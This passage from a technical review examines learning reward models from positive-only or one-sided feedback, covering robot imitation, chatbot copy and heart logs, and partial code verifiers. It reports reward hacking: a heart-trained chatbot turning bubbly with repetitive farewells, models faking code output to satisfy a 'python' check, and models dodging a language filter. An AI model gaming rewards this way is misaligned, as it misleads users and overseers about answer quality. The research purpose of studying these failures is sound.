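For the over-generous reward model, they use the threshold of 0.5 mentioned in the previous section as a gate. If r(s) is the predicted reward for a state s, the agent receives

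r̂(s) = [D(s) > 0.5] · r(s),

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positive examples are now all the states with known rewards, including bad ones. If the owner has given a low rating to cups under a cloth, that state is a positive example too, because the designer can check the model's prediction there. So D estimates whether the prediction is reliable, and says nothing about whether the owner would like the outcome. The formula assumes that predicted rewards are never negative, since otherwise replacing a prediction with 0 could raise it.

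The gate removes rewards for unfamiliar states, good or bad, so an agent that finds a new and better way to do the task may get no reward for it.

The conference version of Xu and Denil's paper is the better one to implement from, because the preprint gives the same update in both branches of the algorithm and swaps the expert's and the agent's averages in one formula. The conference version uses the training steps described in the previous section.

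### What the experiments found

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks: walking, lifting the banana and stacking one block on another. They used 200 trajectories for stacking and 50 for each of the other tasks, and repeated each experiment five times. The demonstrations came from policies they had trained on the true reward, which they hid from the learner. For the reward models, they used the same numbers of trajectories with true rewards attached, recorded at different stages of training, so these included both good and poor behaviour.

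In the imitation experiments, every method came close to the expert at walking, but results differed on the two arm tasks, lifting and stacking. Ordinary GAIL failed at lifting from the start. GAIL with altered training images learned to lift, but the positive-unlabelled version learned much faster and came close to the expert. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version reached a clearly higher peak but did not match the expert.

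Xu and Denil also checked the lifting discriminators on demonstrations and failures held out of training. Both discriminators rejected the failures. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, as in the experiment by Żołna and colleagues. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted both sets of demonstrations throughout.

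The gate did even better. It prevented the exploits described above, reached the best possible performance in stacking, and was the only method compared that roughly matched the performance of the true reward in lifting. An alternative that trained several reward models and took the lowest prediction failed in walking, because none of the models was reliable in the states the agent reached. A gate that treated all the agent's states as unreliable improved at first and then got worse, because its discriminator overfitted to the rated trajectories.

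In another test, the irrelevant objects on the table were cubes in the training data and longer blocks in the agent's environment. A discriminator could identify all of the agent's states from this difference. Both positive-unlabelled methods did better than their counterparts that treated the agent's states as negative, and the gate stayed close to the best possible performance.

### A fixed class prior and a changing pool

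According to the paper's abstract, these improvements come "without any additional assumptions". But the formula, unlike GAIL, requires a class prior, which the conference version describes as "assumed to be known". Xu and Denil chose 0.5 by trial. It was the best value in lifting for both imitation and the gate, but they expect the best value to depend on the task and the number of demonstrations.

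They then kept η fixed while the agent improved. A perfect discriminator accepts every demonstration and every success by the agent, and rejects every failure. Under the 0–1 loss, P⁻ is then 1 and U⁻ is the share of successes in the pool. Since the discriminator never accepts a failure, U⁻ − η · P⁻ should be zero at every stage.

| Successes in the pool | U⁻ | U⁻ − η · P⁻ with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
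| 5% | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.40 |

When the agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the formula cuts off the −0.45. If β is close to zero, the discriminator can wrongly accept another 45 of every 100 states in the pool without increasing the risk. Xu and Denil's algorithm even pushes the discriminator in this direction. When the term is strongly negative, the algorithm trains it to accept more of the agent's states or to be less confident about the demonstrations.

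When the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the perfect discriminator has an estimated risk of 0.40. The discriminator can reduce this to zero by rejecting 40 of the 90 successes in every 100 states while still accepting all the demonstrations. This requires distinguishing the agent's successes from the expert's, which is the problem that GAIL had. If the discriminator cannot distinguish them, rejecting both kinds only raises the risk. The pressure to reject the agent's successes is weaker than in GAIL, where it starts with the first success and continues until the discriminator rejects them all. Here it starts only when successes make up more than half of the pool, and it stops when the discriminator accepts no more than half of the pool.

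In Xu and Denil's lifting experiment, the discriminator accepted more of the agent's states as the policy improved, and the accepted share ended close to η. They take this as a sign that the method works, but it does not show that η was right, because the formula pulls the accepted share towards η from both sides, whatever the true share of successes.

A value of 0.5 is still defensible, however, because the pool stores past behaviour and so still contains early failures after the policy has become good. A policy that now succeeds 90 per cent of the time could easily have a pool that is half successes. The early problem also did less damage than the arithmetic allows, since the discriminator for the lifting task rejected nearly all the failures that Xu and Denil had kept out of training. Those failures presumably looked so different from the demonstrations that the network could easily tell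 them apart.

The problem late in training may be more serious. Xu and Denil report that the imitation method does not eliminate overfitting and that its performance in the two arm tasks eventually levels off and declines. They suspect that the constantly changing data is the cause, and they describe choosing η adaptively as an open challenge. In the preprint, they say that a constant η works well in practice but is "not a strictly correct thing to do", and suggest changing it on a schedule or keeping a running estimate. The decline fits the calculation for a pool with many successes, but they did not test whether a better η would prevent it.

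### Learning from a fixed pool of recordings

The prior no longer changes if the agent learns only from recordings. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) presents one such method, ORIL. ORIL trains a reward model to separate demonstrations from unlabelled recordings, uses it to score all the recordings, and then trains a policy on the scored data without new trials. To discourage memorisation, it trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled recordings.

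A fixed prior still has to be correct, and ORIL uses η = 0.5 throughout. By the rule in the previous section, its classifier then accepts any state whose success probability exceeds α/(2 × 0.5) = α. If a quarter of the pool is good (α = 0.25), it accepts even states that fail almost three times in four.

For the four tasks with a simulated arm, the paper reports that about a quarter of the 8,000 recorded episodes succeeded and that each successful episode had a one in sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration. That should give about 125 demonstrations per task, but the paper lists between 161 and 298. The highest number, for stacking a toy banana, would imply that about 60 per cent of the episodes succeeded. So it is hard to tell how wrong 0.5 was, or even whether it was too high for every task.

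Scores on two of the tasks show how much the treatment of the pool matters. Each score is an average over three runs, and the maximum is 400.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Copy everything in the recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, pool treated as failures | 173 | 232 |
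| Learned reward, pool treated as unlabelled | 214 | 257 |
| Learned reward with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Treating the pool as unlabelled added 41 points in one task and 25 in the other. That still left a gap of 98 points to the true reward in the first task and 43 in the second. TRAIL, which needs no class prior, did slightly better on one task and much worse on the other.

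A further experiment made the prior more wrong, although that was not its aim. In nine other control tasks, the top fifth of episodes counted as successes, and a tenth of those became demonstrations, so about 18 per cent of the pool was good. For four of these tasks, the researchers doubled the data by adding only poor episodes, which lowered α to about 9 per cent, and left η at 0.5. ORIL's score rose by 10 per cent and 1 per cent in two tasks but fell by 13 per cent and 27 per cent in the other two. The score from copying all the recordings fell in all four. A badly wrong prior can evidently be harmless in some tasks, perhaps because the policy needs only a rough ranking of its recordings, but nobody could have identified those tasks from the demonstrations and recordings.

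### When the agent succeeds in a different way

The risk formula also assumes that the agent's successes have the same distribution of features as the expert's. If they don't, U⁻ − η · P⁻ no longer measures the loss on failures, even if η is correct.

Suppose the robot discovers the drying rack, which the owner likes but has never photographed. Half of its runs end with the cups on the rack and half with them under the cloth, so α is 0.5, and the designer correctly enters 0.5. Three discriminators accept every photograph. The first also accepts the rack, the second accepts the cloth instead, and the third accepts neither. For the first two, U⁻ is 0.5 and the term is 0. For the third, the term is −0.5, which the formula raises to zero if β is zero. All three then have an estimated risk of zero.

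The algorithm's corrective step would push the last discriminator to accept more of the pool, but it does not favour the rack over the cloth. Xu and Denil acknowledge in their preprint that the choice of which unlabelled examples to accept depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern the network tends to learn first. In the test with differently shaped blocks, this bias happened to help. None of the agent's states looked exactly like the training data, but the arm and the banana looked the same in both, and the network apparently relied on them.

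A running estimate of the prior would not solve this problem and could make it worse. The estimators described earlier require that α · f₊(x) not exceed f(x), where f₊ comes from the photographs and f from the pool. If the robot learns to use the cupboard every time, f is 0 for the dishwasher while f₊ is 3/7. The largest possible α is then 0, which would mean that the robot never succeeds, even though every attempt is now a success.

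### Learning from finished tasks only

Some methods need only examples of the finished task, such as the owner's photographs, instead of demonstrations. In VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, a discriminator compares such examples with the current policy's behaviour, as in GAIL. But it has a fixed form:

D = p/(p + π),

where π is the probability that the policy takes the given action in the given state, and p is the quantity that the network learns. The policy trains on p instead of D. An action that the agent takes often therefore does not lose reward merely because the agent takes it often. The formula makes no such allowance for how often the agent reaches a state, so a competent agent can still lower the score of the states where it succeeds.

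VICE also requires the designer to specify whether success should occur at every step, at one particular step or at least once during the run. The photographs don't determine this choice. For the cup robot, requiring success at least once removes the incentive to reach a mediocre state early and collect reward there until time runs out.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses no reward function. Its method trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later. The classifier learns from the success examples and from its own prediction for the next step, so a state from which the agent can easily reach a good state also gets a high score. In the paper's experiments, the method did better than VICE, ORIL, and Xu and Denil's method, and was the only one of the four that learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail.

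Eysenbach and colleagues are also unusually explicit about what such examples leave open. Their equation is a rearrangement of one from the previous section,

y(x) = α · f₊(x)/f(x),

but f(x) is now how often the person who supplied the examples was in state x, successful or not, and α is how often that person succeeded. The examples give f₊ but not f. If somebody completes a task in two ways, we cannot tell which works better without knowing how often they tried each.

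The usual solution is to take f from the agent's data, which assumes that the person and the agent visit the same states equally often. Eysenbach and colleagues say that earlier methods, including VICE, make this assumption without stating it. In their example, a person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly uses the shelves near the floor. Because the eye-level shelf is common in the examples and rare in the robot's data, the robot infers that the person prefers it and struggles to reach it, although the person may not care which shelf the robot uses.

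They report that their method often works even when the assumption is false. They also propose a cautious alternative, which trains the policy to do well whatever the person's habits were. This is equivalent to minimising the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, so the policy is again trained to match a distribution, much as in GAIL.

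## Reward models from clicks, copies and one-sided checks

When people chatting with a language model copy a paragraph, share an itinerary or tap a heart, the service records a mark much like the cup owner's. As with the cups, a missing mark does not prove that the answer was bad.

The propensity also varies with the features. Wang and colleagues point out that users often paste good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation.

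### Splitting a copy into preference and action

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM, which treats a copy as the joint result of a preference and an action. For each pair of a prompt and an answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user acts on that judgement, and Y is 1 if the log contains a copy. Then

Y = Y* · T.

They assume that liking and acting are independent given the features x. The share of copied answers is then e(x) · y(x), where e(x) is the probability that T is 1. This is the same equation as for the cup log.

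There are four possible combinations:

| Group | Likes the answer (Y*) | Acts (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every copied answer belongs to the first group. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three, so the method gives each a probability. Write ŷ and ê for the current estimates of the success probability and the propensity. The probability of no copy is 1 − ŷê, so for an uncopied answer the three probabilities are, up to a tiny constant that the paper adds:

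- negative and active: (1 − ŷ)ê/(1 − ŷê)
- positive and passive: ŷ(1 − ê)/(1 − ŷê)
- negative and passive: (1 − ŷ)(1 − ê)/(1 − ŷê)

For an unmarked dishwasher state with ŷ = 0.5 and ê = 0.4, the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The second is the weight that Elkan and Noto give to unmarked examples, except that ê can now differ between outcomes.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Two small networks read the output of a frozen language model. One computes ŷ and the other ê.
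2. The program calculates the group probabilities and holds them fixed for the rest of the step.
3. The preference network takes a step to reduce −[w · log ŷ + (1 − w) · log(1 − ŷ)]. The weight w is 1 for a copied answer and the "positive and passive" probability for an uncopied one.
4. The action network takes a step to reduce −[v · log ê + (1 − v) · log(1 − ê)]. Here v is 1 for a copied answer and the "negative and active" probability for an uncopied one.

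The preference network then serves as the reward model.

### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues used three datasets with explicit ratings instead of real clicks or copies. They turned the ratings into "liked" or "not liked" by splitting them at the median, then hid some of the positive labels. The ratings measure helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality as scored by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They left the test labels intact so they could check each reward model's predictions against them.

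They report R² and mean absolute error. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For mean absolute error, lower is better. SelectMix, in the third row, is a method for learning when some labels are wrong.

| Method | HelpSteer: R² | Error | UltraFeedback: R² | Error | PKU-SafeRLHF: R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers treated as bad | 0.118 | 0.391 | 0.146 | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.289 |
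| Non-negative estimator | 0.279 | 0.269 | 0.467 | 0.202 | 0.647 | 0.128 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.262 | 0.475 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.142 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.521 | 0.196 | 0.787 | 0.105 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets, but the lowest mean absolute error only on the third. On HelpSteer, the non-negative estimator, which is nine years older, has a clearly smaller error. In a separate test, disabling either of two parts of ImplicitRM lowered R² on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, its lead in R² over the naive method fell from about 0.65 when the log contained a tenth of the liked answers to about 0.10 when it contained nine tenths.

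They then used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the policy more likely to produce answers with positive results and less likely to produce those with negative results.

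The resulting safety scores for one of the two models, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, are the shares of responses to harmful requests that another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged safe:

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers treated as bad | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| SelectMix | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

With the second model, Qwen3-Instruct-4B, ImplicitRM scored 0.982, 0.987 and 0.897, compared with 0.908, 0.922 and 0.809 for the naive method. The judge is instructed to count any refusal as safe, so these scores do not measure whether the trained models still answer harmless questions.

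The source of the improvement is also unclear. According to the appendix, the simulated user acts on every liked answer and half of the disliked ones, and the program then hides or restores marks at random to reach a chosen share. The log doesn't record actions on disliked answers. So every liked answer seems to have had the same chance of a mark, which is random labelling. With enough data, the naive classifier then converges to c · y(x), which has the right order but the wrong scale. R² penalises this scale error, but GRPO removes it when dividing by the standard deviation. The better safety scores presumably reflect how well the networks learned from limited data, not the removal of bias from unequal propensities. That bias is the main reason for a separate action network, but the simulation doesn't seem to contain it.

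### Which factor is the preference?

The paper's title refers to unbiased reward modelling, and its Theorem 3.2 states that the preference loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true labels. The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, which would be enough to calculate y(x) directly.

The dishwasher shows how much this assumption leaves open. Its labelling rate is 0.2. If training starts from ŷ = 0.5 and ê = 0.4, the average weight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, so ŷ stays where it is. If it starts from ŷ = 1 and ê = 0.2, every unmarked state gets a weight of 1, and ŷ stays at 1. In general,

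s + (1 − s) · ŷ(1 − ê)/(1 − ŷê) = ŷ whenever ŷê = s.

If training reaches any split of the labelling rate into two factors, it therefore stays there. A network that scores all answers with the same parameters can't represent every split, but that restriction comes from the network's design rather than from the users.

Swapping preference and action also swaps the two losses. Furmańczyk and colleagues proved the same symmetry for two logistic factors. Suppose users like 50 per cent of the factual answers and copy 80 per cent of the ones they like, while they like 80 per cent of the conversational answers and copy 10 per cent of the ones they like. They then copy 40 per cent of all factual answers and 8 per cent of all conversational ones. Swapping the two factors gives the same copy rates, but users now seem to like 80 per cent of the factual answers and only 10 per cent of the conversational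 ones.

The networks have the same architecture and read the same input, so something else has to break this tie. By default, the input comes from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a trained reward model, which makes preferences equally easy for both networks to extract. The reward model isn't essential. Across five ordinary language models used in its place, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF ranged from 0.689 to 0.806, compared with 0.422 to 0.613 for the naive method.

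The networks' starting values could break the tie, and so could the data used to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues report neither the starting values nor which labels they used for stopping. If they used the true ratings, that would favour the right assignment, but a company with only a copy log has no such ratings.

The good R² values show that the two factors did not fully swap. If the simulated propensity was constant, a complete swap would have produced a constant reward with an R² of about zero. But a high R² does not prove that the method separated the factors. Suppose both networks start with identical outputs. Their weights and losses are then identical too, so their outputs stay identical throughout training and both end at the square root of s(x). Suppose also that users like half of all answers, that the features reveal which half, and that the log contains copies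 of half of the liked answers. The naive classifier gives the liked answers 0.5, for an R² of 0.5. The square root gives them 0.71, which raises the R² to 0.83, even though both methods put the answers in the same order and neither has learned anything about preference. Real networks start from random values and won't match this exactly, but the example suggests testing such methods on data where propensity and preference rank answers differently.

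Training the policy by comparing answers to the same prompt removes part of the problem. If the propensity depends only on the prompt, all the answers share the same factor, and GRPO cancels it. The difference in propensity between factual questions and conversation would then do no harm, even with the naive reward. The harm comes from differences in propensity between answers to the same prompt. For example, a tidy list is easier to paste than a careful explanation, so users may copy it more often even if the explanation helped them more.

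### Hearts and praise in real logs

Meta has trained a chatbot using the hearts that real users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts, which only about 0.1 per cent of answers receive. They used the naive method on a very large scale, treating every answer without a heart as a 0.

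Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predicted score for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained two new versions with this score as part of the reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them than the baseline, and the version with three times that weight received 28 per cent more. But the helpfulness and safety scores fell, the tone became noticeably more bubbly, and optimising too hard for hearts led to repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

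This is expected if the log determines s(x) but not its factors. A designer can predict the rate of hearts and train a model to increase it, but 28 per cent more hearts could mean better answers or answers that attract more hearts for the same quality. Han and colleagues observed that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell probably raises the propensity. Their training procedure picked the best of four sampled answers, which removes differences between prompts but still favours an answer that adds a goodbye.

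They do have some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. When the share of a user's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. However, the heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

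Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations: WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where they mostly came to compare models. In 109 conversations labelled by hand, praise was rare, while corrections, rephrased requests and other signs of dissatisfaction were common in later messages. These logs contain some negative examples, which a record of copies does not. However, a language model with an improved prompt found only 36 per cent of the feedback messages, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

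The praise itself was unreliable, and can evidently mean different things on different websites. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were on average of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were attempts to get around the model's safety training, with users praising the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality. Wang and colleagues assume that a copy always indicates a liked answer, and name accidental clicks as a problem for later work, but modelling misclicks won't solve the problem of users who sincerely like harmful answers.

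Liu and colleagues found that using this feedback to steer a model towards praised responses and away from criticised ones can make it worse. Using the content of the complaints helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer and more complex ones.

### Checks that can prove only failure

Software tests produce the opposite kind of data, in which failures are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. A program that fails a test is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on an input that nobody tested. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability.

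The earlier equation applies here with failures in place of successes. The share of outcomes that the check rejects equals the probability of failure, 1 − y(x), times the probability that the check catches that kind of failure. A low rejection rate can therefore result from good answers or a weak check. If rejections are always correct, the pass rate is an upper limit on the success rate, just as the labelling rate is a lower limit when the marks are always correct.

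Xu and colleagues compared several checks with the full set of tests or the known answer. These are the results for answers from Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Check | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and permitted values | 73.0% | 34.8% |
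| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same model looks for errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Rejections were always right in the first four rows and 95.8 per cent right in the last. A CodeContests problem has on average 1.9 public tests and 12 tests in the full set. The figures imply that the public tests accepted about 32 per cent of the model's answers, although only 25 per cent were correct.

Standard training would reward everything the check accepts, including the wrong answers. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) only lowers the probability of the rejected ones:

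1. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, and the check rejects some of them.
2. For each rejected answer, the program computes Δ, the log of its probability under the current policy minus the log of its probability under the original model.
3. Each rejected answer adds a loss of (2/β) · log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where β is a constant.
4. The program adds up these losses, divides by 16, and multiplies by k/16, where k is the number of accepted answers.

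The loss in step 3 pushes less hard on an answer the policy already avoids. Its slope is 2σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. The slope starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. With the paper's β of 0.1, it falls slowly and is still about half its original value when the answer has become 22,000 times less likely.

The factor k/16 is there for problems the policy cannot yet solve. If the check rejects all 16 answers, k is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Lowering the probability of 16 failures would only move probability to other answers, which could easily be failures too. The accepted answers affect how much the loss lowers the probability of rejected ones, but the loss never counts any accepted answer as correct.

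Xu and colleagues tested two models on the five tasks and mainly measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 46.9 per cent before training, 48.9 after GRPO and 52.9 after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, it was 44.9, 48.3 and 52.1. NOPO scored highest in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The exception was mathematics with Qwen3-8B, where the check caught only 8.8 per cent of the wrong answers, so NOPO had few failures to learn from.

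In these tests the models were tested on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the results of the partial checks. A comparison on other coding benchmarks is therefore more convincing. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5 per cent on three benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 23.7 before training and 23.3 after GRPO.

The result looks quite different with a single attempt:

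| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests, 1 attempt | 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

With NOPO, the model solves more problems when given 512 attempts, but its first attempt is hardly better than before, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. GRPO was the better choice here for someone who wants one working program and has no complete set of tests to pick it out of 512 attempts, even though GRPO rewarded wrong answers.

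The first-attempt results fit a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge: negative examples identify answers to avoid but not the answers that should become more likely instead. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, a wrong answer that passes the tests 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer that fails them 70 per cent of the time. If training removes the failing answer and the other two grow in proportion, the model is right 33 per cent of the time. If all the freed probability goes to the other wrong answer, the model is still right only 10 per cent of the time. Every answer passes the tests in both cases. Long training can also make the model's output increasingly random, so the researchers monitored this and used the last version saved before it happened.

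### When the check rejects correct answers

NOPO relies on rejections being right, but a reward that counts every uncopied answer as a failure also rejects good answers that nobody copied. The damage depends on whether these mistakes are random.

Random mistakes mostly seem to weaken the learning signal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for a group of answers to the same problem. Each reversal flips the sign of the group's learning signal, so the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size but keeps its direction, ignoring penalties for bad formatting and limits on the size of each update. With p at 20 per cent, the average score was within 1 percentage point of training without errors, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. The margin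 of error is wide, with the 95 per cent interval for p at 20 per cent running from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Users who never copy a certain kind of answer cause a different problem, because the same good answers go unrewarded every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at each encounter with a problem and say that their controlled experiments do not cover such persistent blind spots. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built them in on purpose. They trained two small language models on long sums with decimals, where a program can verify every answer, and made the verifier wrong in specific ways. The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts on new sums:

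| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that do not use it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

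Systematically rejecting correct answers lowered Qwen's score by less than a point, and OLMo's by half a point in one version and about 9 in the other. Wrongly accepting answers did much more harm. When the password was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code and then make up a result.

False rejections did so little damage because the models could usually find correct answers that the verifier would accept. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learned to do the sums in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language-detection software. Training took longer, but accuracy still improved.

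But a score for correct sums doesn't measure what the models gave up. The English answers were fine, and anyone who wanted them would have lost them. Similarly, if the cup owner never marks states where the cup is in the dishwasher, a robot that learns only from her marks will use the cupboard every time. The table will still be clear, so she may not notice any loss until the cupboard is full.

A one-sided check can shift a model from one kind of correct answer to another only if the other kind exists. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model learns nothing in a subject area where the verifier rejects every answer. A log from users who never copy conversational answers would have the same effect. Every such answer would get a reward of zero, and GRPO, which learns only from reward differences within a group, would not change how the model converses.

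## Different goals that fit every example

Even if the cup robot's reward model classified every state in the log exactly as the owner would, it could still misrepresent her goal, because a thousand runs by one robot contain only a few of the ways an evening can end.

The log does rule out some wrong goals, such as "no cup in sight". That goal fits all 140 marks, since a cup in a closed cupboard or a dishwasher is hidden. But a cup under a cloth is hidden too, and the owner left all 500 cloth states unmarked. Under random labelling c is at least 0.4, so if she liked those states, the probability that all 500 stayed unmarked would be at most 0.6⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹¹.

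The goals "cups in the cupboard or the dishwasher" and "cups in the cupboard, the dishwasher or the rubbish bin" agree on all 1,000 states, because no run ended with the cups in the bin. They also give every possible pattern of marks the same probability, whatever the owner's marking habits. Another million runs would not help tell them apart if none ended with the cups there.

A gap like this is harder to notice when two features always occur together. Suppose the robot switches off the kitchen light whenever it has put the cups away, and leaves it on when it has thrown a cloth over them. The light is then off in the same 500 states in which the cups are put away. A designer who checked the features one at a time would find hundreds of examples of each value, and could miss that no example shows a dark kitchen with cups on the table. If the reward model learned "light off", the robot could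 earn its reward by switching off the light without putting the cups away.

Further practice can fill such gaps if the designer keeps retraining the reward model. Once the robot starts leaving the cups on the table in the dark, those states enter the unlabelled pool. None of them resembles the states the owner marked, so under random labelling they count as bad. States with cups in the bin would also come to count as bad, but only after the robot had put some there.

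### Learning from marked successes alone

The unmarked states ruled out "no cup in sight". Marked states alone can never contradict a goal that is too broad. A single marked dishwasher state disproves the goal that only the cupboard will do, but no marked state can disprove a goal that every state satisfies.

Gold studied this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), for a learner that receives sentences of an unknown language. The sentences can come in any order, but each one eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and it succeeds if it settles permanently on the right guess. Gold showed that no learner can always succeed if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one.

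The same argument works for a kitchen with infinitely many places for a cup. Suppose the candidate goals are every finite list of acceptable places, plus "anywhere". If the owner keeps showing the same 40 places, the learner must eventually settle on that list, because those may be the only places she accepts. But an owner who means "anywhere" could also repeat the old places for a long time before showing each new one. The learner would then keep returning to a finite list and never settle on "anywhere".

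Cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language (Johnson, 2004), although views differ about what the theorem shows. Angluin (1980) worked out which sets of candidates avoid the problem. Each goal must have a finite set of telltale examples that no narrower candidate contains in full. "Anywhere" has no such set here, because any finite set of places is itself a candidate.

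It is harder still to guarantee that the learner will find the exact goal after a number of examples fixed in advance. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that this is possible only if there is a limit to how many positive examples any two candidate goals share. Every possible photograph of cups in a cupboard fits both "cupboard" and "cupboard or dishwasher", so no fixed number of these photographs is sure to separate the two goals.

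A designer might settle for a goal that is approximately right. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only positive examples but whose errors count over all outcomes, good and bad. The safe answer is the closure of the examples, which contains the outcomes accepted by every candidate goal that fits them. If the true goal is among the candidates, the closure never includes a bad outcome, but it may leave out too many good ones. According to an older result, the condition for avoiding this is that the set of all finite intersections of candidate goals has finite VC dimension.

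Suppose each kitchen has one score for tidiness and another for the condition of the cups. If the owner requires each score to lie within some range, the good kitchens form a rectangle, and the learner can use the smallest rectangle that contains the scores from her photographs. But if she trades one score off against the other, so that a straight line separates good kitchens from bad ones, positive examples alone are not enough to learn that line.

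Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 kinds of kitchen whose scores lie on a circle, so that a straight line can separate any one kind from the rest. One kind is bad and appears in half of all runs. The others are good and equally common, and the owner supplies 50 photographs of them. Any kind she has not photographed could be the bad one. A learner that accepts all the unphotographed kinds is wrong half the time, and one that rejects them all rejects about 95 per cent of the good kitchens. A few dozen unlabelled runs would be enough to identify the bad kind, because about half of them would show the same unphotographed kitchen.

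Unlabelled data thus show where a wrong acceptance would be common, but they don't help a learner with the bin. The error measure weights each outcome by how often it occurs, so a learner can be wrong about the bin and still have an error of zero.

The main result of *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* concerns learners that must name one of the candidate goals, even if the closure isn't among them. In a kitchen version of one of its examples, the owner may want the cups only in the cupboard, only in the dishwasher, or in either of these or on one particular shelf out of a great many. Her photographs show the cupboard and the dishwasher but no shelf. Every candidate that fits the photographs includes a shelf, so the learner picks one at random from N shelves. It then accepts any particular bad shelf with a probability of at most 1/N, which keeps the expected error small. Ben-David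 and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the candidates always let the learner randomise so that it is unlikely to accept any particular bad outcome.

That is less reassuring for a reward than for a classifier. The learner has almost certainly picked the wrong shelf. This mistake causes few errors while cups seldom end up there, but a robot rewarded for using the shelf may put every cup on it.

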